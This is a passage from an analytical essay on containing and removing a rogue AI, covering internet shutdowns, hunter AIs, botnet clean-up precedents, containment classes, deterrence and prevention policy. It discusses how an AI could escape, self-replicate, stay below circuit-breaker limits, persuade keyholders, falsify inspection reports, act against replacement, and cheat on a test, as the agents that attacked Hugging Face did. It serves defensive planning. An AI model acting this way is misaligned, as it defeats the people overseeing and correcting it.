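Defenders can also ask computer owners to install a hunter, an advantage he does not discuss. Microsoft already sends a malware removal tool to Windows computers with its automatic updates. If most owners agreed, the hunter would have to break into far fewer machines, and people could restrict it more tightly. It would still have to break into machines whose owners refused or where the AI had blocked updates.

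Vermeer concludes that AI tools are highly speculative but relatively more likely to be effective than a nuclear pulse or an internet shutdown. They could in principle target the AI wherever it was without cutting off everyone else, and a hunter would remove copies, which an internet shutdown can't do. But he is comparing them with two options he thinks would probably fail. Nobody has built either AI tool, so they may look better partly because nobody has found their flaws yet.

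The tools would also interfere with each other. Vermeer suggests releasing the hunter first and shutting down the internet afterwards. Gruetzemacher, a peer reviewer of Vermeer's paper, would contain the AI first, because a hunter can't quickly cut off the power or connections that the AI needs. That order gives the AI less time to spread, but the hunter then has to cross a network that people have just shut down, and the data centres running the hunter have to stay on. Filtered connections that carried little besides the hunter would be a compromise, if someone had set them up beforehand.

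### Which AI systems defenders could trust

If one model went rogue while most others stayed loyal, the loyal ones could look for its weak points, repair software and check one another's work. Numbers help a great deal in a search, so a large majority of loyal systems might find copies faster than the rogue AI could make them.

But defenders would have to know which systems they could trust. Copies of one model share its faults, so if a company's most capable model has gone rogue, the company can hardly rely on other copies of it to lead the search. A model from another developer would be safer, but it may have similar faults because developers use similar data and methods.

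In a crisis, defenders would have little time to find out which AI systems they could trust. They could limit the harm from a bad choice by giving AI systems work that people or simpler programs can check. If an AI reports that a machine is suspicious, a technician can look at it. A report that a machine is clean is much harder to verify, and an AI trying to protect the rogue would only have to falsify a few of these reports. Defenders would want an unrelated system to recheck the machines reported clean, because a second copy of the same model would add little to the first search.

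### Conficker, Welchia and Emotet

Nobody has yet had to eradicate a rogue AI, but people have spent decades trying to eradicate computer worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to another. Criminals often use infected machines as a botnet, a network they control remotely.

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and used a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had just fixed. Many owners had not installed the fix. Senki's *Conficker Working Group* puts the number of infected systems at more than seven million in late October 2009. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) followed the clean-up and found nearly a million machines still infected after six years, although the criminals had long abandoned them. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by about 37 per cent a year. At that rate, it would take roughly 30 years to get from a million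 infected machines down to one.

Removal was slow mainly because owners of infected computers did little. Conficker switched off Windows updates and blocked security companies' websites, so automatic repairs did not reach many machines. Several countries set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but Asghari and colleagues found no sign that the centres made a difference. Two North American internet providers told them that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others were soon reinfected. The Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, received reports that cleaned machines were reinfected after a restart, so it wrote a "vaccination" program to go with its removal tool.

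Welchia, a worm from August 2003, came closer to what Vermeer has in mind. Its unknown author wrote it to remove another worm, Blaster, which had started spreading a week earlier. Welchia entered computers through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's patch and was programmed to delete itself the following year. But it generated so much traffic searching for more machines that it clogged networks, including one used by the US Navy and Marine Corps, and disrupted check-in at Air Canada. Blaster was still common enough in January 2004 for Microsoft to release a removal tool. Welchia met Vermeer's requirement for a way to end the program, but it did most of its damage by spreading before its expiry date.

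Police had much tighter control when they removed Emotet, a botnet that spread through spam and rented out access to the computers it infected. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries, listed in Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021), took over its servers. NetSec.news reports an estimated 1.6 million infected devices at the time. On 25 April, German police used Emotet's own servers to send those devices a module that uninstalled the malware, according to HKCERT's *Emotet malware is back and rebuilding its botnet via TrickBot*. Because the module did not copy itself, it could not clog networks as Welchia had. But it changed software on computers whose owners had not asked for this, and it left behind any other malware that Emotet had installed.

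Emotet returned in November, almost ten months after the takedown, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*. Another botnet, TrickBot, had begun installing a new version of Emotet on machines it controlled. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security company Check Point report that a group of companies took down 94 per cent of TrickBot's core servers in October 2020, yet TrickBot was the most widespread malware in three separate months of 2021. Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* cites researchers who attribute Emotet's return largely to the operators of Conti, a ransomware business.

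So the police seem to have cleaned the infected computers thoroughly, and Emotet came back because people still had the means and motive to rebuild it. The same could happen with an AI if its weights were public, or if a criminal or a government had kept a copy. Eradicating the AI would then also require finding the people able and willing to bring it back.

Removing every copy of an AI could be harder or easier than these precedents suggest. Air and colleagues expect that AI would let a worm find new flaws, change how it evades detection and persist while defenders tried to remove it. Conficker's surviving copies lasted for years without doing any of this. But Conficker could survive on an old home computer that nobody looked after, and the owner of an accelerator would have a stronger reason to help with removal than someone with a slow but working PC.

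### Keeping the numbers low instead

Removing every copy may not be necessary. Smallpox is the only human disease that health authorities have eradicated. They control many others, such as measles, by vaccinating enough people that each case causes, on average, fewer than one new case. Outbreaks then die out, even though the virus still exists.

The same threshold applies to anything that copies itself. Defenders who took ten days to remove each copy would fall far behind if every copy produced another in eleven hours, as might have happened in the replication experiment. Ten days would be fast enough if suitable machines were so scarce that a copy needed 20 days to produce another. Defenders can therefore succeed by finding copies sooner or by making new hosts harder to find, without doing either perfectly.

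Conficker looks like a success by this standard. Its infected machines contacted 250 new web addresses every day to look for instructions, and the criminals needed to control only one of them. A group of companies and researchers registered or blocked the addresses in advance, so millions of machines stayed infected but received no instructions. Shadowserver's *News & Insights* records a less complete result from the same approach against StealC, a program that steals passwords. Police acted against it in June 2026 and again in November. Neither operation eliminated it, but they took servers away from the criminals and gave victims a chance to change their passwords.

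P4 is most convincing if stopping a rogue AI means removing every copy. Suppressing the AI would be easier, and might be enough against stray copies (case B). A few copies of a small model that were short of hardware and constantly losing machines would be a nuisance much like today's malware. Gruetzemacher also thinks people could begin to recover while a contained AI survived, though he expects recovery to be much easier once the AI is gone.

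Suppression fails if a single copy can do catastrophic harm. Unlike a single case of measles, one copy of a very capable AI might plan an attack, especially if it could persuade people to help it. The danger posed by each remaining copy therefore matters more than the number of copies. Defenders may be able to tolerate a weak model on a stolen graphics card for years, but not a leading model on a forgotten server. The danger can also grow over time if a surviving copy improves itself or cheaper chips give it more places to run.

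The work also has no end date, and mistakes can do serious harm. In March 2009, the group blocking Conficker's addresses made two small errors that let the criminals reach some of the infected machines and install a new version, which generated 50,000 addresses a day instead of 250. In April, an update to that version began selling fake antivirus software for $50 to $100, and nearly a million people bought it.

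People could at least keep blocking addresses for years. But if an AI stays weak only because the internet is off, or because people are doing without the essential services it runs (case C), they couldn't keep suppressing it for long. They would then need either a less disruptive way to suppress it or a search thorough enough to let them switch everything back on.

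## How far preparation could improve the odds

Vermeer's doubts about nuclear pulses, internet shutdowns and AI tools all concern a government that has not prepared for the emergency, because he considered only what the United States could do alone and at short notice. That excludes options that require long negotiations. He also set aside more local measures, such as cutting the power to data centres, but calls them "likely critical elements of an overall strategy".

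His findings therefore support C1 (that people cannot rely on response) only for a world that has not prepared. He says much the same. If governments and companies had agreed beforehand who would do what, many local, regional and national responses could start quickly, and nobody would have to fall back on a single worldwide action that would do great damage and probably fail.

### Obstacles that planning can remove

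Planning would help with some of the obstacles Vermeer found, but not all of them.

| Tool | What planning could fix | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing internet routes | Each government could order its own backbone companies to act at an agreed time | An AI might build routes of its own |
| Disconnecting exchanges and cables | Operators could install equipment for a quick disconnection and train staff to use it | Satellites and private links would need separate arrangements |
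| Shutting down the directory | The 12 root server operators could agree to act together | An AI can use stored addresses |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Nuclear powers could agree on how to signal what they were doing | The damage, and the doubt about whether it would work |
| Hunter/killer AI | Developers could build and test one, and computer owners could agree to let it in | It may need as much freedom as the AI it hunts |

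Preparation would help most with the cables and exchanges and least with the directory, however long its operators rehearsed. Vermeer thinks a full physical disconnection is infeasible unless parts of the internet are rebuilt so that operators can cut it quickly, which would be a huge project but an engineering one.

A system that can quickly disconnect a country from the internet would also be a target. A hostile state, or the AI itself, could take it over and cut off hospitals and investigators, so the system's owners would have to guard it very closely.

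### Gruetzemacher's three classes

Gruetzemacher's 2026 plan for response is the most complete. He adopts Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control, in which regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible, and treats the two cases as separate problems. A response plan is useless by definition if regaining control is impossible, and only earlier work could have helped. If regaining control is extremely costly, people need a plan for containing the AI, removing it and recovering.

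He then divides the costly cases by cause. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI deliberately works against human control. In an accidental one, no AI does this, but many AI systems might, for example, compete for electricity or money so fast that they drain a power grid or a market before anyone can step in.

An accidental runaway usually ends when something separates the systems driving it. Gruetzemacher therefore wants automatic circuit-breakers that trip at a preset limit and that people can soon reset. American stock exchanges already halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically when readings leave the safe range. An adversary would adapt, so against one he wants people to escalate step by step, as Cold War strategists proposed for nuclear crises. Each step would need approval from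 a higher level and would stay in force until people verified that it had worked.

A response would target the infrastructure the AI needs to run. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production, and power generation and distribution. He thinks an AI would need all five to operate worldwide, though some of them might be enough for it to operate in one region. How much of this infrastructure people should restrict depends on how severe the incident is.

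| Class | What the incident justifies | Against an adversarial AI | In an accidental runaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Local measures, up to one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using AI tools against it | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, compulsory human checks |
| 1 | Serious limits on essential infrastructure | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying the AI computing power, acting with other countries | Emergency shutdown orders, dividing the national network, emergency control of computing power |
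| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production, and accepting catastrophic harm to prevent something worse | Shutdowns in several countries at once, cutting links across borders |

The ladder for cutting off electricity to a single site applies only within class 0, where the AI is still confined to one data centre. Gruetzemacher expects few incidents to fall just above that class, because an AI that has spread beyond one data centre has probably reached many more than two or three. Officials might therefore have to move straight from handling a local problem to handling a national emergency.

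He suggests using a class of containment once the damage from the incident exceeds roughly what that containment would cause. Taken literally, this rule would make officials wait too long. A rogue AI that has spent a week quietly copying itself may have done almost no damage, but a shutdown could prevent the most harm at that point. Officials would have to compare the damage from containment with the harm they expect without it, as in the test for destroying hardware.

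Gruetzemacher sorts adversarial cases by how capable the AI is and how deeply embedded it is in infrastructure. A capable AI that has only just escaped is in what he calls the self-exfiltration window, between cases A and B. For a short time, it still depends on machines that people can identify. Preparation could make a large difference, because nobody would have time to look up which company owns the machines and who has the authority to stop them. A capable AI that is already deeply embedded is close to case C, where people would have fewer options even with a plan.

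### Where automatic switches could go wrong

Gruetzemacher thinks companies and governments could install circuit-breakers now without much political difficulty. But automatic switches can have unplanned effects, like the chain of disconnections in northern Virginia in July 2026. A rogue AI that knew the limits could stay just below them, or trip the circuit-breakers on purpose. Gruetzemacher also wants a compromised circuit-breaker to leave the system disconnected, which is sensible for an experimental agent but dangerous if a hospital depends on the system.

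His accidental cases include "slow capture", in which people depend on AI for so long that they lose the skills to manage without it. A circuit-breaker would not restore those skills, and a city that can't run its water supply without AI would soon have to switch the AI back on.

### From "impossible" to "extremely costly"

Resilience is preparation that makes society harder to attack and better able to bear a shutdown. Gruetzemacher claims that it can make recovery extremely costly in cases where it would otherwise be impossible. He proposes that experts list the conditions that keep recovery possible and that engineers then secure them, starting with the easiest. In one of his examples, hardware in robots would stop them working unless they regularly received a signed permission from a system under human control. In another, people could always shut down a large power system by hand, whatever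 had happened to its computers, and two people would have to authorise a restart in person.

The rule for robots would help against the worst version of case C, in which robots have replaced the human maintenance crews. If the robots stopped after a week without a signature, the AI would still need whoever controlled the signing key. It might steal the key or threaten its holders, but it could not simply let everyone die. But the rule would have to take effect before robots became common, and in every country that made them.

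The list of conditions also has to be nearly complete. As an invented example, suppose an AI has 50 separate routes to permanent control, and people have a 95 per cent chance of closing each one. They would close all 50 only about 8 per cent of the time, and on average two or three would stay open. Closing most of the routes would still be useful, because the AI would have to find an open one and use it before anyone stopped it.

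Moving a case to "extremely costly" may not help much either, since a class 2 shutdown could itself kill a great many people. Gruetzemacher's examples also assume that systems secure today would withstand a superintelligence. He bases this on work by two RAND researchers, who offer it as a hypothesis.

### Defences built on physical limits

Vermeer and Heitzenrater (2025), in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, propose building defences on limits that apply to every attacker, however clever. They start from a RAND working paper in which Edward Geist and Alvin Moon looked for things that even a superintelligent computer could not do. The limits Vermeer and Heitzenrater use concern how much computation a problem takes, what anyone can learn from a given piece of information, and what anyone can do to physical objects.

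The clearest example is the one-time pad, a method of encryption. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a yes or a no, written as 1 or 0, and they have already shared the result of a fair coin toss. If it was heads, she switches the digit, and if it was tails, she leaves it alone. An eavesdropper who sees a 1 can't tell whether Alice meant yes and the coin landed tails, or meant no and it landed heads. A longer message needs a new toss for every digit.

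If the tosses were random, secret and never reused, then P(*M* | *S*) = P(*M*), where *M* is the message and *S* is what the eavesdropper sees. Seeing the coded message leaves the probability of every possible message unchanged, even for a superintelligence.

The security of ordinary encryption is less certain. A 256-bit key has about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ possible values, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need nearly 4 × 10⁵¹ years to try them all. But nobody has proved that no faster method exists, and a superintelligence might find one.

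Vermeer and Heitzenrater imagine an AI called AIvan that tries to intercept messages between Alice and Bob. They make AIvan steadily more capable, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, and the defenders add a protection each time. The defenders take the keys offline, shield their equipment against radio signals, change to encryption designed to resist quantum computers, and finally use a one-time pad. With each protection, AIvan has to use more time, computing power or energy and is more likely to be detected, though Vermeer and Heitzenrater do not claim that the defenders become invulnerable.

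A one-time pad protects only messages, and most of what people need to defend is something else. Weapons, water supplies, laboratories and driverless cars would each need their own protection, and keeping them offline might not be enough. The Stuxnet worm, written by humans and discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian nuclear equipment that had no internet connection, apparently after people carried it in on USB drives. An AI that invented a new kind of weapon might not have to break into any existing system. Building all these protections would take years, which would be too late if AI went from human-level to far beyond it within months.

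A well-defended power station is safer from any AI, regardless of who trained it or where it runs, including open-weight models that criminals have altered.

### Persuading the people who hold the keys

An AI that can't break through its confinement may still persuade someone to release it. In the early 2000s Yudkowsky played a confined AI in text conversations with volunteers who were supposed to keep him confined. He persuaded the volunteer to release him in three of five games, and did not publish what he had said. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is never certain to work and that each attempt risks exposing the AI. They suggest requiring several people to approve an action, or dividing a secret among them so that nobody can use it alone.

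Suppose an AI must persuade three people and has a 10 per cent chance with each. If the chances are independent, it succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average. With 1,000 sites to try, its chance of at least one success is about 63 per cent. But it would leave hundreds of witnesses, because the first person approached would refuse nine times out of ten. Requiring three people helps least if a single lie, such as a forged order from the president, would fool them all.

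Requiring more approvals can also help the AI. If a shutdown needs three people to agree, the AI only has to dissuade one of them. With a 10 per cent chance of dissuading each person, it would succeed 27 per cent of the time. Stopping a system should therefore take fewer people than restarting it. Gruetzemacher's rule that two people are needed to restart a power station follows this pattern. But an AI that wanted a blackout might then have to persuade only one person.

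### Food, medicine and electricity

Resilience also means reducing the harm a shutdown does to the people who order it. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to act in time if they know their country can cope. In the earlier example of a national shutdown, a government needed to be 25 per cent sure that the alarm was real. If reserves halved the harm from a needless shutdown, it would need to be only about 14 per cent sure.

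He would start with food, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. The quantities are manageable: about 600 grams of wheat a day provides roughly 2,000 calories, so feeding 340 million Americans for a month would take some six million tonnes, about an eighth of a typical American wheat harvest. Distributing it would be harder, because mills and bakeries need electricity, and lorry firms and shops need working networks to take orders and payments. Reserves would be most useful close to where people live, in a form they could eat with little preparation.

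Medicines are harder to store. Insulin, for example, has to stay cold. Patients on ventilators at home need electricity within hours. Gruetzemacher adds that some cold regions could be especially vulnerable to losing natural gas in winter. He doubts existing government plans would cope with a crisis on this scale.

The National Preparedness Commission, which promotes crisis planning, told British ministers to catch up with other European states that plan for the worst case, according to Food Industry Network's *UK supply chain unprepared for major shocks such as war, report warns*. Switzerland has long required companies to keep several months' supply of staple foods, fuel and some medicines. Such reserves are easier to defend politically than precautions that would help only against AI, because they would also help in a war or a pandemic.

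Making a shutdown easier to bear also makes it easier to misuse. Iran's domestic network helped the government keep most people off the foreign internet. A country that prepared for shutdowns would need strict rules about who could order one and for how long.

### Whether an AI would be deterred

Gruetzemacher thinks resilience could also discourage a rogue AI from trying to take control. The AI would be less sure of succeeding, and if people could survive a drastic shutdown, it would have more reason to believe they would carry one out.

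Suppose an AI expects to get 30 per cent of what it wants by behaving well, everything if it takes control, and nothing if it tries and fails. It gains by trying only if its chance of success is above 30 per cent. Preparations that reduced that chance from 40 per cent to 20 would deter it. But if its developer was about to replace it with a model that had different goals, it might expect to get only 1 per cent by behaving well, and even a 20 per cent chance of success would be worth taking. Gruetzemacher accepts that an AI facing replacement might take large risks.

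An AI that could be deterred might instead wait for a better opportunity. And deterrence works only on an AI that weighs the consequences of a takeover. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test, so better food reserves would not have deterred them.

### What the preparedness plans ask for

RAND's 2025 plan, by Elika Somani and colleagues, concentrates on procedures. They found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response. They want governments to agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it, consider compulsory incident reporting, track computing resources and protect whistleblowers. They want developers to write escalation procedures, rehearse them regularly and prepare ways to contain an AI quickly.

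Apollo Research's plan puts more weight on limiting what an AI can access before anything goes wrong. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers don't yet understand well enough which abilities and tendencies lead to loss of control. They would therefore limit where people use a model, what it has access to, and what it may do with that access. An AI that books hospital appointments, for instance, needs to read the calendar but not to delete medical records. Such limits can fail in practice, as the ones on OpenAI's test agents did.

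Stix and colleagues also call for emergency plans that are easy to carry out. They expect AI systems eventually to have, or be able to get, enough access to cause a loss of control if something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so they would want response plans even if researchers solved alignment.

According to the law firm Burges Salmon, a report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recommended that a UK AI bill let the government demand information from AI companies, direct what they do in an emergency and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. The Centre also wanted regular tests of the whole country's readiness, with leading AI companies taking part. Longterm Wiki lists a February 2026 publication by the Centre, *How the UK Government can govern the risk of loss of control*, which Gruetzemacher describes as a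 study of gaps in the government's approach.

### What governments and companies have adopted

Parts of these plans were in place by late 2026, though not always because of the plans themselves. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, requires leading developers to report critical safety incidents, including loss of control. But it counts a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, so the attack on Hugging Face would not have qualified as one. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats loss of control as a risk that developers must assess and reduce. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is the kind of escalation procedure that Somani and colleagues wanted, but the company introduced it after the attack.

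There is still no shared definition of loss of control. Under a bill from US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, an AI that merely departs from its operators' rules could count as out of control. Stix and colleagues reserve their most serious category for human extinction. The difference matters because officials have to know which events should trigger an emergency plan.

Britain has done more to prepare for emergencies in general than for AI. The UK Government (2026) says in its progress report on its Resilience Action Plan that it has introduced five Chief Resilience Officers as part of a scheme to strengthen local emergency planning. Its AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on the most advanced AI, leaving no bill to grant the powers the Centre recommended.

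### Tests that nobody has run

Smith and colleagues report that players in the Robot Insurgency exercise wanted resilience, rapid technical analysis and a ready response plan, but the scenario gave them none of these. RAND could run the exercise again with two groups and give only one of them agreed shutdown procedures, food reserves and a contact list. If the prepared group did no better, the case for preparation would be much weaker.

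Other tests would need real equipment. A group of hospitals could work for a day without outside networks, or a cloud company could practise shutting down a large site, including its generators. Security teams could have today's best models attack a defended control system. These tests would reveal ordinary faults, such as a missing key or an out-of-date telephone number, that are easy to fix in advance but could ruin a response in a real emergency.

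We would learn less from drills about an AI more capable than any that exists, especially one that had studied the defences and expected the drill. Gruetzemacher's plan also leaves out detection and verification, so it begins after someone has recognised the emergency, and P3 is the claim that this recognition comes too late. A one-day exercise also wouldn't show whether a month's reserves would last a month, and no government is likely to stop its country's food deliveries for a month to test them.

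## Whether weak countermeasures are a reason to rely on prevention

Nobody has yet tested how much preparation would help, so suppose the pessimist is right that people cannot rely on response (C1). That alone may not show that they should rely mainly on prevention (C2). Vermeer comes close to making this inference, but he words it carefully. He writes that the likely lack of effective tools "highlights the importance of prevention", and concludes that if people have no effective solution to a crisis caused by a rogue AI, "it will be imperative that we never encounter such a crisis".

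This shows how much depends on prevention, but not whether prevention works. Vermeer doesn't rank the approaches he mentions, which include stopping AI development, research on alignment and using other AI systems as guardrails. He also doesn't compare prevention as a whole with work on better responses, so a reader could accept his whole paper and still think any additional money should go to response.

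### A simple model of the choice

Let *p* be the chance that a dangerous AI gets loose, *r* the chance that response stops it, and *D* the damage if response fails. The expected loss is *p*(1 − *r*)*D*.

Suppose *p* and *r* are both 10 per cent. Lowering *p* by one percentage point reduces the expected loss by 0.009*D*. Raising *r* by one point reduces it by only 0.001*D*, because response matters only in the one case in ten where an AI gets loose. If *p* and *r* are both 50 per cent, the two changes reduce the expected loss equally.

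| Chance an AI gets loose (*p*) | Chance response stops it (*r*) | Saved by lowering *p* one point | Saved by raising *r* one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.009*D* | 0.001*D* |
| 10% | 50% | 0.005*D* | 0.001*D* |
| 50% | 10% | 0.009*D* | 0.005*D* |
| 50% | 50% | 0.005*D* | 0.005*D* |
| 90% | 10% | 0.009*D* | 0.009*D* |

Lowering *p* by one percentage point saves 0.01(1 − *r*)*D*, so prevention is worth more when response is weak. To that extent, C2 follows from C1. But raising *r* by one percentage point saves 0.01*pD* whatever *r* is, so response is no less worth improving when it is weak. Only a low *p* makes improving it less valuable, so the best reason to neglect response is that prevention has succeeded.

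Even an extreme pessimist, who thinks an AI is 90 per cent likely to get loose and that response has a 10 per cent chance of stopping it, should value lowering the first probability by one percentage point as much as raising the second by one. They can justify neglecting response only if they believe that nobody can raise the second probability at a reasonable cost. The weakness of today's tools is some evidence for that, but tools that nobody has worked on much are usually weak.

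Prevention's nine-to-one advantage in the top row also depends on measuring changes in percentage points. Because the loss is proportional to both *p* and the chance that response fails, halving either one saves the same amount. Here that means cutting *p* from 10 per cent to 5 or raising *r* from 10 per cent to 55, and the formula doesn't show which is easier.

### Cost, neglect and side effects

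With *p* and *r* both at 10 per cent, response is the better investment if improving it by a percentage point costs less than a ninth as much as improving prevention by a percentage point. That might be the case, because a list of telephone numbers and a rehearsed shutdown of one data centre are inexpensive, while a method of aligning a superintelligence could take decades to find. Fields that few people have worked in often have easy gains left, and detailed plans for response, such as Gruetzemacher's, are very recent. But the easy gains may run out quickly, and they may do little against the most capable AIs.

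The model also leaves out the harm done by responding. If responding does damage *C* whether or not it works, the expected loss becomes *p*[(1 − *r*)*D* + *C*]. If *C* is a fifth of *D*, lowering *p* by one percentage point reduces the expected loss by 0.011*D* instead of 0.009*D*, because preventing the crisis also prevents the damage from the shutdown. P5 therefore gives some support to C2 even when response works.

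Some measures improve both *p* and *r*. A register of accelerators would help a regulator enforce limits on training and help responders find stray copies. Other measures improve one and worsen the other. A company that built a hunter/killer AI to raise *r* might also raise *p*, since that AI could itself go rogue.

### Whether prevention can succeed

C2 also depends on people being able to lower *p*, and prevention has to work at every developer, every year. Suppose five companies each have a 2 per cent chance per year of letting a dangerous AI get loose. The chance that at least one does over ten years is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. Halving each company's yearly risk reduces the total only to about 39 per cent. These numbers are invented, but people trying to remove every copy of an AI face the same arithmetic.

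Alignment research aims to produce models that act as people intend. Researchers struggle to check whether they have succeeded, because a model may behave well in a test only because it recognises that it is being tested. Even complete success would not stop a criminal from training an open-weight model to do harm.

Limits on development avoid that problem by restricting what people may build, for instance by capping the computing power used in a training run. Governments can count and track chips, much as they track the materials for nuclear weapons. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer chips, so a fixed cap allows more capable systems every year. Slowing development gives everyone more time, but it helps only if developers use that time well and their rivals slow down too. A halt would be the most restrictive limit and would need the widest agreement.

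Experts have doubted that governments can be persuaded to do much of this. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar questioned 24 American specialists in three rounds in January and February 2025. They judged 11 kinds of measure, and by the end had become more sceptical that most were feasible. They were most hopeful about voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks, and least hopeful about mandatory standards, mandatory audits and restrictions on who may develop AI. They also thought comprehensive federal measures were unlikely within five to ten years.

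The sample is small, and it predates the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds. The participants also judged how desirable and politically possible each measure was, so a measure could score badly and still work if a government adopted it. But a pessimist who rejects internet shutdowns partly because governments would never agree to them should apply the same standard to an AI treaty.

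### The dispute over pacing

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for the industry to slow down. One reason was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors. The other was the Hugging Face attack, which had shown him what a misaligned swarm of agents might do. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

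Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive or attack, and studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now that models do show such behavior, he believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment research before they reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed a slowdown rather than a halt. He wanted every leading company to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies to agree on standards and on limits to the speed of progress, and governments to seek an agreement that included authoritarian states.

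The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk of xAI thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers, but a model can escape without being released. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, came from an internal test.

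The two governments that mattered most were hostile to the proposal. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI. Amodei had given China some reason for suspicion, since he was asking for its cooperation while wanting to keep it behind. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he also wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

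Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but asked why the industry should regulate itself. Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. His stake in the outcome is a good reason not to take a company's word for how fast it is going, though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

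An outside check in November showed both the use and the limits of such access. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's warning that the speedup might hold only for well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, or that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress. METR suspected that AI caused much of the speedup. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to tell by how much, according to NDTV's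 *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei then announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, until at least January. The company would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable ones. OpenAI's leaders published their own essay the same day, proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

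The delay is at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and related work, was moving more than 100 other employees, and began training sensitive models on isolated machines to make their weights harder to steal. Smaller experiments continued. Some readers had dismissed the September essay as marketing for Anthropic's share sale, but this delay came 11 days after the sale. (A cynic could reply that the investors had already paid.)

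Six weeks is far short of the year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. METR estimated earlier in 2026 that the length of task agents can complete doubles every four months. At that rate, it grows by about 27 per cent in six weeks. Amodei seems to accept that one company can't do much alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he asks for a law that would include speed limits, audits and embedded evaluators. But he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely.

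Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed law but thinks Amodei asserts that last point without arguing for it. Anthropic tries to stay near the front so that other companies will copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz replies that staying near the front also makes those companies race harder, which isn't worth it if even Anthropic's practices are "woefully inadequate".

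### Whether people get a second try

Yudkowsky and Soares think that pacing is far from enough. They and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where they work, want an international treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Engineers usually master a dangerous technology by failing and correcting their mistakes. With superintelligence, they would have to develop their methods on AIs too weak to overpower people, then rely on those methods for an AI strong enough to do so. If the methods failed then, nobody would be left to try again.

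This argument applies however the AI would win, and it explains why Yudkowsky and Soares put so little weight on response. The main question is whether AI goes from safe to fatal in one step. If capability grows through stages at which a failure is serious but survivable, people get several tries. The Hugging Face attack looks like such a failure, since OpenAI improved its monitoring as a result. They would answer that lessons from agents that hardly hid may not apply to an AI that hides well.

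A halt to advanced AI development would be very hard to enforce. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest that nobody should be allowed to own more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. That is roughly one server, so inspectors would have to watch a great many sites. Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that states would have to be ready to destroy a data centre that violated a treaty, so their form of prevention still relies on force.

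Negotiating a worldwide shutdown in advance would involve many of the same obstacles. Governments would have to agree, find the hardware and deal with the ones that cheat. But negotiators would have years, while responders to a rogue AI might have hours. Negotiators would also have no rogue AI working against them, and they could hold another round of talks if one failed. These advantages are a better argument for prevention than the weakness of response, and they would hold even if the tools for response were quite good.

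### Several layers, or resilience first

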